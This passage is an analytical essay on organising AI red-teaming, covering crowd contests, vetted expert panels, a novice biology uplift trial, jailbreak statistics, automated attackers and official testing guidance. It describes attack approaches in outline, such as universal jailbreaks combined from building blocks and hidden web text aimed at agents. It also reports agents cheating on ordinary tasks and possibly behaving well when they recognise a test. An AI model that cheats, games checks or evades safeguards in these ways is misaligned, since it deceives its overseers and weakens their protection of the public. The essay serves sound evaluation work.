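Collins and Evans dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that anybody might have it. The farmers were simply experts, and there were few of them. By the same reasoning, scientists who speak outside their own specialism have no more authority than any other citizen. For example, a virologist who has never attacked a model is a layperson on jailbreaks.

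### How AIDS activists won a vote

People can also acquire expertise to gain a say. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes American activists who changed how researchers tested AIDS drugs. Mark Harrington, one of their leaders, had studied German art and film. After joining, he stayed up one night listing all the scientific words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. Richman later considered Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor.

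Learning the language was one of four tactics Epstein identifies. The activists also presented themselves as the representatives of patients, tied moral arguments to methodological ones, and took sides in existing disputes among researchers.

One such dispute was about how strict the rules for patients in drug trials should be. Many researchers wanted uniform groups of patients who took no other medicines, because this made the results easier to interpret. Others thought a trial should resemble ordinary medical practice, and the activists backed them. The activists pointed out that strict rules led desperate patients to lie to get into trials or to take other drugs in secret, which could make the data less reliable. They won support for trials that admitted a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines. Activists also became full voting members of the government committees that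 oversaw the development of AIDS drugs.

The activists knew how patients behave when a trial is their only hope of treatment, which many researchers had overlooked. That knowledge helped them win their seats, but they also had leverage. They organised demonstrations of more than 1,000 people, and they could encourage or discourage patients from enrolling and following the rules, which the researchers needed patients to do.

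AI red teamers have no comparable movement behind them. Because a few contestants produce most of the successful attacks, a dozen of the best could refuse to enter until the organiser let them help choose the targets. This seems unlikely, though, because they compete with one another for money.

The activists' success also created problems. Their leaders were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, and these self-taught experts became divided from other activists. Some later came to support the tidy trials they had once criticised. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) argues more generally that laypeople who engage with experts take on much of the experts' culture. Red teamers could change in the same way, since a contestant who learns exactly what a developer rewards may stop noticing anything else.

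### Knowledge of hazards, models and adversaries

Testing a model for misuse draws on knowledge of the hazard, of how to attack models, and of how a real adversary would act. A virologist understands the hazard and a jailbreaker knows how to attack models, but neither is likely to know how a terrorist group recruits people, buys equipment without attracting attention, or decides to give up. An experienced investigator might know this.

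Organisers often pay too little attention to the adversary. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that misuse tests routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated or vague. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing by six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the subject
- organisational capacity
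- infrastructure
- money
- time available

This would make results easier to interpret, because a model that gives novices little help over a weekend might still help novices who have a year and a group of friends.

Academic credentials are good evidence only of knowledge of the hazard. The best evidence of attack skill is a record of successful attacks. Knowledge of adversaries is harder to check. Gupta and colleagues sensibly accepted long careers in the military, intelligence or the police as evidence of it, but people with such careers may know more about plotters who were caught than about those who were not.

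The lawyer from Melbourne who topped Gray Swan's original Arena is what Collins and Evans would call an experience-based expert. The lawyer outperformed the other entrants in a contest open to everyone, so the result is not evidence that ordinary members of the public are good at breaking models. A background outside computing may even have helped. Majumdar and colleagues note that many red teamers lack training in subjects outside their technical field, such as law and linguistics.

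A lawyer with no technical training may no longer be able to top the Arena. Attacking an agent may involve hiding text on a fake website or posting images to a forum. Gray Swan's chief executive, Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of able and willing testers has shrunk because the work is more technical.

Anyone can still register for the Arena, but the task is now too technical for some of them. Gray Swan's beginner exercises should help non-technical people who have time to learn. Developers could also pair people who have good ideas for attacks with programmers who can set them up. Without such help, an open contest may increasingly attract the kind of people a developer already employs.

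### Novices who stand in for the attacker

Some tests need participants who know very little about the subject. Developers worry that a model could turn a novice into a capable attacker, and a specialist can't test this by pretending to be a novice. A virologist would correct a wrong instruction almost without noticing and ask better questions than a beginner.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The research organisation Active Site ran it from 26 June to 22 August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a real laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic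 sequence.

The participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to work out which materials to request. They had no human guidance, and Active Site blocked email and messaging. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial tested capability rather than safeguards.

Access to the models made no significant difference to the main result. Four people in the language model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The model group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

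Only nine people finished, so the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The data are compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Partial progress gives more information, and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though they could not rule out zero benefit. They conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not greatly increase what novices could complete but may have helped a little, which seems fair.

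The trial also showed things that a panel could not have learned by reading the models' answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with access to the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Some commentators took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people acquire only through practice. If so, better models might not make novices much more dangerous. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND challenged this reading in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026). They had gone through participants' laboratory notebooks and chats with the models.

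One task began with choosing the right materials from a list, which requires no manual skill. A closer look found that, of the 56 people in the model group who had requested the right materials, only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Many of the others had also requested wrong materials and then used those, and some had chosen the right materials but the wrong method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on step was 12 out of 29, or 41%. The original analysis had counted all 56, which put the rate at 21% and made it seem that the hands-on work had stopped most of them.

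Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, which probably explains part of what looked like a lack of skill. The 41% may be slightly too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been more careful workers. Even so, the reanalysis makes the 2025 result much less reassuring. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The older models also gave worse answers to poorly worded questions, which novices are likely to ask.

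Novices are unusual participants because they become less useful as they learn. Like patients in a drug trial, they have no say in the design. But the AIDS activists showed that the subjects of a trial may understand it in ways its designers don't. Four people in Active Site's internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools for the study, which the rules didn't allow. Excluding them didn't change any conclusion. In a longer trial with more at stake, more people might do the same, and former participants would be good people to ask about preventing it.

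The trial also covers only one combination of the attributes on Zhang's list. Of the novices who took part, 81% were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker might have accomplices and far more time but no such laboratory, so the trial's result could understate or overstate the risk, depending on the attacker.

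### Security theater and the right to decide

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red teaming was security theater, meaning a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They examined six exercises, on early models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 104 research papers. They concluded that companies might well be doing useful work in private, but that offering red teaming as the answer to every safety concern came close to security theater.

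A review of six red-teaming exercises found no agreement about who should do the testing, and each type of team had its own bias. Crowds recruited online or at events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, so they concentrated on harms that were easy to produce. Handpicked experts had more time, in some cases months, but whoever picked them influenced which risks they examined. None of the six exercises gave a crowd open-ended instructions, generous resources, and support from specialists who could judge its findings. Contests have since given crowds weeks to work, but usually with fixed targets.

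Feffer and colleagues also found that all six exercises uncovered problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. They suspected that conflicting interests might keep a company's own team from ever recommending that decision. An outside team might recommend it but would usually have no power to enforce it.

This criticism is now partly out of date. Developers have fixed many flaws that outsiders found, and Zhang notes that Anthropic withheld a Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns. Amazon's jailbreak also led the government to force Fable 5 offline, but a contestant with the same jailbreak would have found it much harder to get attention.

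Whether a test is just for show depends more on what the organisation does with the findings than on who takes part. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the problems testers find, ranks them, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new ones. By that standard, a closed panel whose findings lead to fixes is better than a contest with thousands of entrants that produces only a leaderboard.

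A defender of developers could reply that it doesn't matter if contests are undemocratic, because finding flaws and deciding how much risk to accept are separate jobs. Collins and Evans similarly distinguish the rights people have because they know something from the rights they have because a decision affects them. A jailbreaker needs to be good at jailbreaking, not representative of the public. But a virologist's preference about how much risk of catastrophe to accept for the sake of a useful model should count no more than anyone else's.

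If that's right, people who want more democracy in AI should focus less on contests and more on risk thresholds. For example, Gupta and colleagues based their 4% threshold for mass casualties from biological plans on historical plots. Specialists can use such records to help estimate how often attacks succeed, but not how much risk the public is willing to accept.

The reply is mostly convincing, but the two jobs overlap when someone chooses what to test. The rules about who could enter an AIDS drug trial looked technical, but they also determined which patients could get experimental treatment. Similarly, an organiser that leaves a type of harm off a contest's list is judging whose safety to check. Schwartz and colleagues favour bringing the public into evaluation, and describe one process that starts by identifying the groups an AI system is most likely to harm. Majumdar and colleagues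 want the people with a stake in a system to state at the outset what it must never do, which, like identifying those groups, requires no skill at attacking models.

People also need to know what they are choosing between. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers asked for small playgrounds. Most didn't know what else they could have had, and they might have answered differently if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Members of the public who had to set a risk threshold without seeing the evidence would be in a similar position, and some of that evidence is too dangerous to publish.

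Collins and Evans's advice about the sheep farmers suggests that someone who can talk to the specialists could represent people who can't. This representative would need access to the restricted results and an income that did not depend on the developer. The arrangement would still rank no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder unless the representative could also delay a release.

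## Dividing the work between open and vetted testers

An organiser can use a crowd and a panel of domain specialists in the same test. The panel writes the questions and a rubric for grading the answers. The crowd attacks the model with its safeguards on, and the panel grades only the few results that look serious. Engineers then turn those results into tests they can repeat on every new model.

Parts of this process already exist in two projects, though neither used a public crowd. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark on national security and public safety, uses dangerous prompts written by human experts. Each prompt has four to seven questions that let a machine grade the model's answer, and a harmless counterpart that shows whether the model refuses too much. At FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) divided the work in a similar way. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, they tested safeguards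 with 360 requests on weapons and cyberattack. Two specialists reviewed each of the 180 most technical requests, and red teamers with no training in the hazards designed the attacks.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has $300,000 and nine weeks to test the biology safeguards of a new model. It could divide the work like this:

| Stage | Who does it | What they see | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
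| Write 40 questions and a rubric | Six specialists, five days each | All the questions, the rubric and a safeguards-off model | $30,000 |
| Attack the safeguards | 400 contestants over three weeks | Ten stand-in questions that are safe to publish, and the model with its safeguards on | $120,000, including $90,000 in prizes |
| Sort the attempts during the contest | An automatic grader and three staff, 15 days each | Contestants' prompts and the model's answers | $27,000 |
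| Try the best jailbreaks on restricted questions | Four professional red teamers, ten days each | The other 30 questions and the jailbreaks that survived sorting | $48,000 |
| Grade the answers | The six specialists, four days each | The answers, without the jailbreaks | $24,000 |
| Build repeatable tests | Two engineers, ten days each, plus computing | The jailbreaks, questions and rubric | $26,000 |
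| Reward reports of dangers not on the list | Anyone taking part | Whatever their stage allows | $25,000 |

Contestants in earlier competitions made several hundred attempts each, so 400 people might make 200,000. Suppose 300 of these break the safeguards. FAR.AI's automatic grader missed 33% of real breaks in biology and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts across all subjects. At those rates, the developer's grader would catch 200 real breaks, miss 100 and raise about 4,600 false alarms. About 4% of flagged attempts would be real breaks.

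The specialists could not grade all 4,800 flagged answers. With two specialists grading each answer, at 25 answers a day, the work would take 384 days of specialist time and cost $384,000, more than the whole budget. Staff can reduce the number by testing each flagged method on all ten stand-in questions and keeping those that work on at least half, since a false alarm will seldom repeat. FAR.AI filtered attacks in a similar way, testing them on eight requests per subject, then 24, then 72, and dropping the failures at each stage.

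Suppose ten different methods survive. The professionals try each one on the 30 restricted questions, producing 300 answers, which two specialists can grade within the 24 days the budget allows. The contestants never see the restricted questions, and the specialists can grade the answers without learning any of the jailbreaks.

### Where the chain can fail

Contestants can try jailbreaks only on the stand-in questions, so the contest won't reveal any that work only on the restricted questions. The professionals should therefore spend part of their ten days attacking the restricted questions from scratch.

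The 100 breaks that the grader missed are hard to find because they are scattered among about 195,000 unflagged attempts. Staff who read a random 1,000 would have only a 40% chance of seeing one. Appeals would take much less work, since contestants can read the model's answer and have a financial reason to complain if the grader rejects a successful break. The real numbers would differ from FAR.AI's, whose sample deliberately included many answers that the grader had flagged. This probably exaggerates the false alarms and understates the misses.

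The same six specialists write the questions and grade the answers, so a mistaken belief about biology could affect both stages. The developer could replace two of them before grading begins, which would require nothing extra except time for the replacements to learn the rubric.

Finally, the developer may change the safeguards after the contest. The engineers' tests will show whether the old jailbreaks still work on the new version, but not whether the change introduced new weaknesses. Finding those requires testers to attack the model again, and this budget includes no money for that.

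### From contest attacks to private tests

Gray Swan already turns contest attacks into repeatable tests on a large scale. Since September 2024, it has run 19 public contests, covering 147 models and 8.5 million conversations, and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. The contests supply attacks for the company's benchmarks, and its Frontier Hazard Tracker lists 17 of these. The company keeps the benchmark items private so that they do not end up in developers' training data.

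This gives the public a result soon after a model comes out, rather than after the next contest. In the benchmark for biological misuse, 2.9% of single attempts broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, compared with 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The rates for chemical misuse were 1.4% and 5.7%. An attacker who made 100 such attempts in biology could expect about three to work on GPT-6.2 Astra, the better-defended model.

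However, the attacks become outdated. A speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, warned that tests with fixed scenarios and non-adaptive attacks can create a false sense of security. The speaker was promoting Gray Swan's Arena as the remedy, but the warning is sound. A developer may have blocked the methods that worked in last year's contest while its model remains vulnerable to new methods.

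Government testers can also use contest data. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US centre was to receive contestants' attack strategies from the injection contest to improve its own measurements, which would let members of the public contribute to government tests they could not join.

### What automated attackers change

A crowd is valuable partly because it makes many attempts, and machines can now do that too. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) repeats the usual argument that manual testing is slow, expensive and liable to miss some attacks, so machines should provide the scale and human experts the strategy. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts for its leaderboard. The whole injection contest had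 a comparable number of attempts.

Timm and colleagues also measured how much human judgment adds. They started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red teamer chose another 500 combinations. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of five subject areas.

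| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 human-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Per attack, the red teamer succeeded about 12 times as often as random search on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. But random search exposed the same weak spots. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five subjects, the two methods' success rates had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made the attacks more effective but did not uncover a different kind of weakness. That may be because both methods were limited to the same 67 building blocks, so neither could find a weakness that required a new one.

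The two models that resisted every random attack may still have universal jailbreaks. By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 random attacks means that up to 0.3% of the possible combinations could be universal jailbreaks. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 could work. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, as human contestants constantly do. Such attacks take more resources but work better against strong defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, so some other approach did work.

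Automation therefore makes a crowd less useful for testing weak models, because a program can easily find dozens of failures in them. On strong models, a crowd can still contribute methods that no toolkit includes, which a program can then try on thousands of requests. An organiser with an automated attacker has little reason to pay for the number of breaks, so prizes should reward attacks unlike any it already has.

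People also decide what automated attackers look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming works, 190 of them automated, and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways, such as length and whether they defined harm. They then rewrote instructions from five real exercises with human testers, naming different risks at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 resulting versions to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models.

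Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a risk very broadly or very precisely than when they were moderately specific. Success rates were also higher when the instructions gave examples of harm and lower when they defined it. Feffer and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the instructions largely determines which risks an exercise can find.

An organiser should not simply copy the instructions that produced the highest success rate. A definition of harm may reduce the number of successes by narrowing the attacker's target, and the remaining successes may matter more. The attackers in the experiment were also AI models, and people may respond differently to the same wording. An organiser that publishes a success rate should also publish the instructions, or explain them in general terms if they are hazardous. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a low rate means that the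 model resists attack well or that the instructions were poor.

### Small professional teams

FAR.AI falls between an open crowd and a vetted panel. It is a small nonprofit whose leaderboard report lists 15 contributors. It uses its toolkit to test at volume and relies on two outside firms for knowledge of the hazards, one for CBRN and explosives and one for cybersecurity. It can keep its questions confidential without screening hundreds of strangers, and it publishes under its own name. It gave the AI companies an unredacted report before publication and offers that version to governments, safety institutes and established security researchers on request.

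FAR.AI's main measure is the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. This was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. These figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

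A team like this has few people to supply new ideas, and one person chose all 500 of the expert attacks. Its members also can't replace the specialists who grade answers. When five red teamers checked 600 answers to see how reliable the automatic grader was, they judged whether each answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess, not whether it was correct. The leaderboard therefore shows how easily the safeguards fail, but not how much the answers would help an attacker. In the invented example, FAR.AI's staff would be well suited to trying the contestants' jailbreaks on the restricted questions.

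### Which tasks can be open in each domain

The best division of labour depends on how many people have the relevant skill and how much harm a leaked result could do.

| Domain | Tasks that can be open | Tasks for vetted testers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Attacking safeguards with stand-in questions; reporting needless refusals | Writing restricted questions, grading answers and testing safeguards-off models |
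| Nuclear | Looking for general jailbreaks on harmless subjects | Anything with sensitive nuclear content, using cleared staff where it may be secret |
| Cybersecurity | Attacking safeguards, hacking simulated networks and reporting jailbreaks | Testing the most capable models without safeguards; handling unrepaired flaws in real software |
| Agents that act against instructions | Proposing scenarios, attacking agents and reporting misbehaviour | Testing unreleased models and reading their private reasoning |

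In biology and chemistry, few people can judge an answer, and a correct one stays dangerous for a long time, so grading must be limited to vetted experts. Open testers can still attempt the attacks if the organiser can find stand-in questions that trigger the same filters. Chemistry may need more specialists per question than biology. FAR.AI's reviewers mostly agreed about the biology requests but were more divided on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedure may have an ordinary industrial use. Students and working scientists could also contribute to open testing by reporting harmless questions that a model refuses.

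US secrecy law rules out most public testing of nuclear content, but a crowd can still look for jailbreaks on other subjects, which cleared staff can then try on nuclear questions. This approach has a reasonable chance of working because Timm and colleagues found that many of the human-chosen jailbreaks worked in three or more subject areas. They also tested radiological and nuclear safeguards themselves, with 72 requests. They scored whether the model complied, so they didn't need to know whether a nuclear answer was right. This avoids confirming a secret, though it would not resolve every difficulty if the model produced one.

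**Cybersecurity.** Many people have security skills, open bounties are long established, and a computer can often check whether an attack works. Even when judging from text alone, FAR.AI's grader missed 11% of true breaks in cybersecurity, a third of its miss rate in biology. Fixes can also be quick. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent that it could exploit about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

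The case for open testing is weaker when a model can find serious flaws in widely used software by itself. A contest that gave thousands of people such a model without safeguards would give them a tool for attacking that software. Vetted testers should do that work, and they need a private way to warn the software's makers about the flaws.

**Agents that act against instructions.** An outsider may hijack an agent, which public contests test well, or the agent may cheat or disobey without any attacker. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

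There are few recognised experts in this field, so an organiser that required credentials would mostly be choosing people with little more experience than those it rejected. The findings also rarely contain anything like a weapons recipe. Both are reasons to open most of the work to the public, including the choice of scenarios. An accountant, for example, may be more likely than a jailbreaker to notice that an agent has quietly altered a ledger. But an agent may behave well because it recognises a test, which its visible actions would not reveal. Testers who can read its private reasoning have a better chance of detecting this, but developers are unlikely to give that access to an open group.

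### What official guidance asks of testers

Europe has the most detailed guidance on outside testers. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models agree to have both their own staff and independent outsiders evaluate those models. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

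To qualify, an outside evaluator needs:

- significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- suitable information security
- an agreement to protect commercial secrets, if the work involves any

Suggested evidence of expertise includes a doctorate, recognised publications, a widely used test of the evaluator's own design, or three years of relevant work. In a new field, study or experience in a neighbouring field can replace those three years, which should help people who test agents. The evaluator may be an individual or an organisation but must not depend financially on the developer or be controlled by it.

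A contest winner could join a qualified team, but a crowd could hardly qualify as a whole, because nobody can check the information security of several hundred strangers. However, the Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of how a developer might search for evaluators. If the developer still can't appoint anyone qualified, it may proceed without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer judges who is qualified, so one that doesn't want outside evaluators could set high standards and report that nobody met them. Publishing the number of applicants and the reasons for rejecting them would make this harder.

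The Code also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that starts with a public call should therefore allow at least eight weeks for the call and the testing. SecureBio had at most 15 business days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

American guidance puts less weight on credentials. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, advises developers in its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) to choose red teams for their ability to succeed at a defined task. Expertise, independence from the developer and a diversity of perspectives all count towards this. The institute warns that knowledge of some weapons risks is scarce and closely guarded. If a red team has less time or expertise than a likely attacker, the developer can compensate by giving the team more access or splitting a hard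 task into smaller ones.

The same draft recommends bounties, safe harbours for outside researchers, and access to less protected models for researchers the developer has vetted. It assigns classified work to government agencies. This arrangement is close to the combined process, but the institute does not describe how each group should pass its findings to the next.

British advice deals more with running an open programme than with choosing its testers. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set it out in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, drawing on AISI's experience of judging the 2025 agent challenge, according to Professional Security. They advise developers to define the scope clearly, deal with the weaknesses their own staff can find before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure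 for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work, as in the invented example. They leave open how public such programmes should be.
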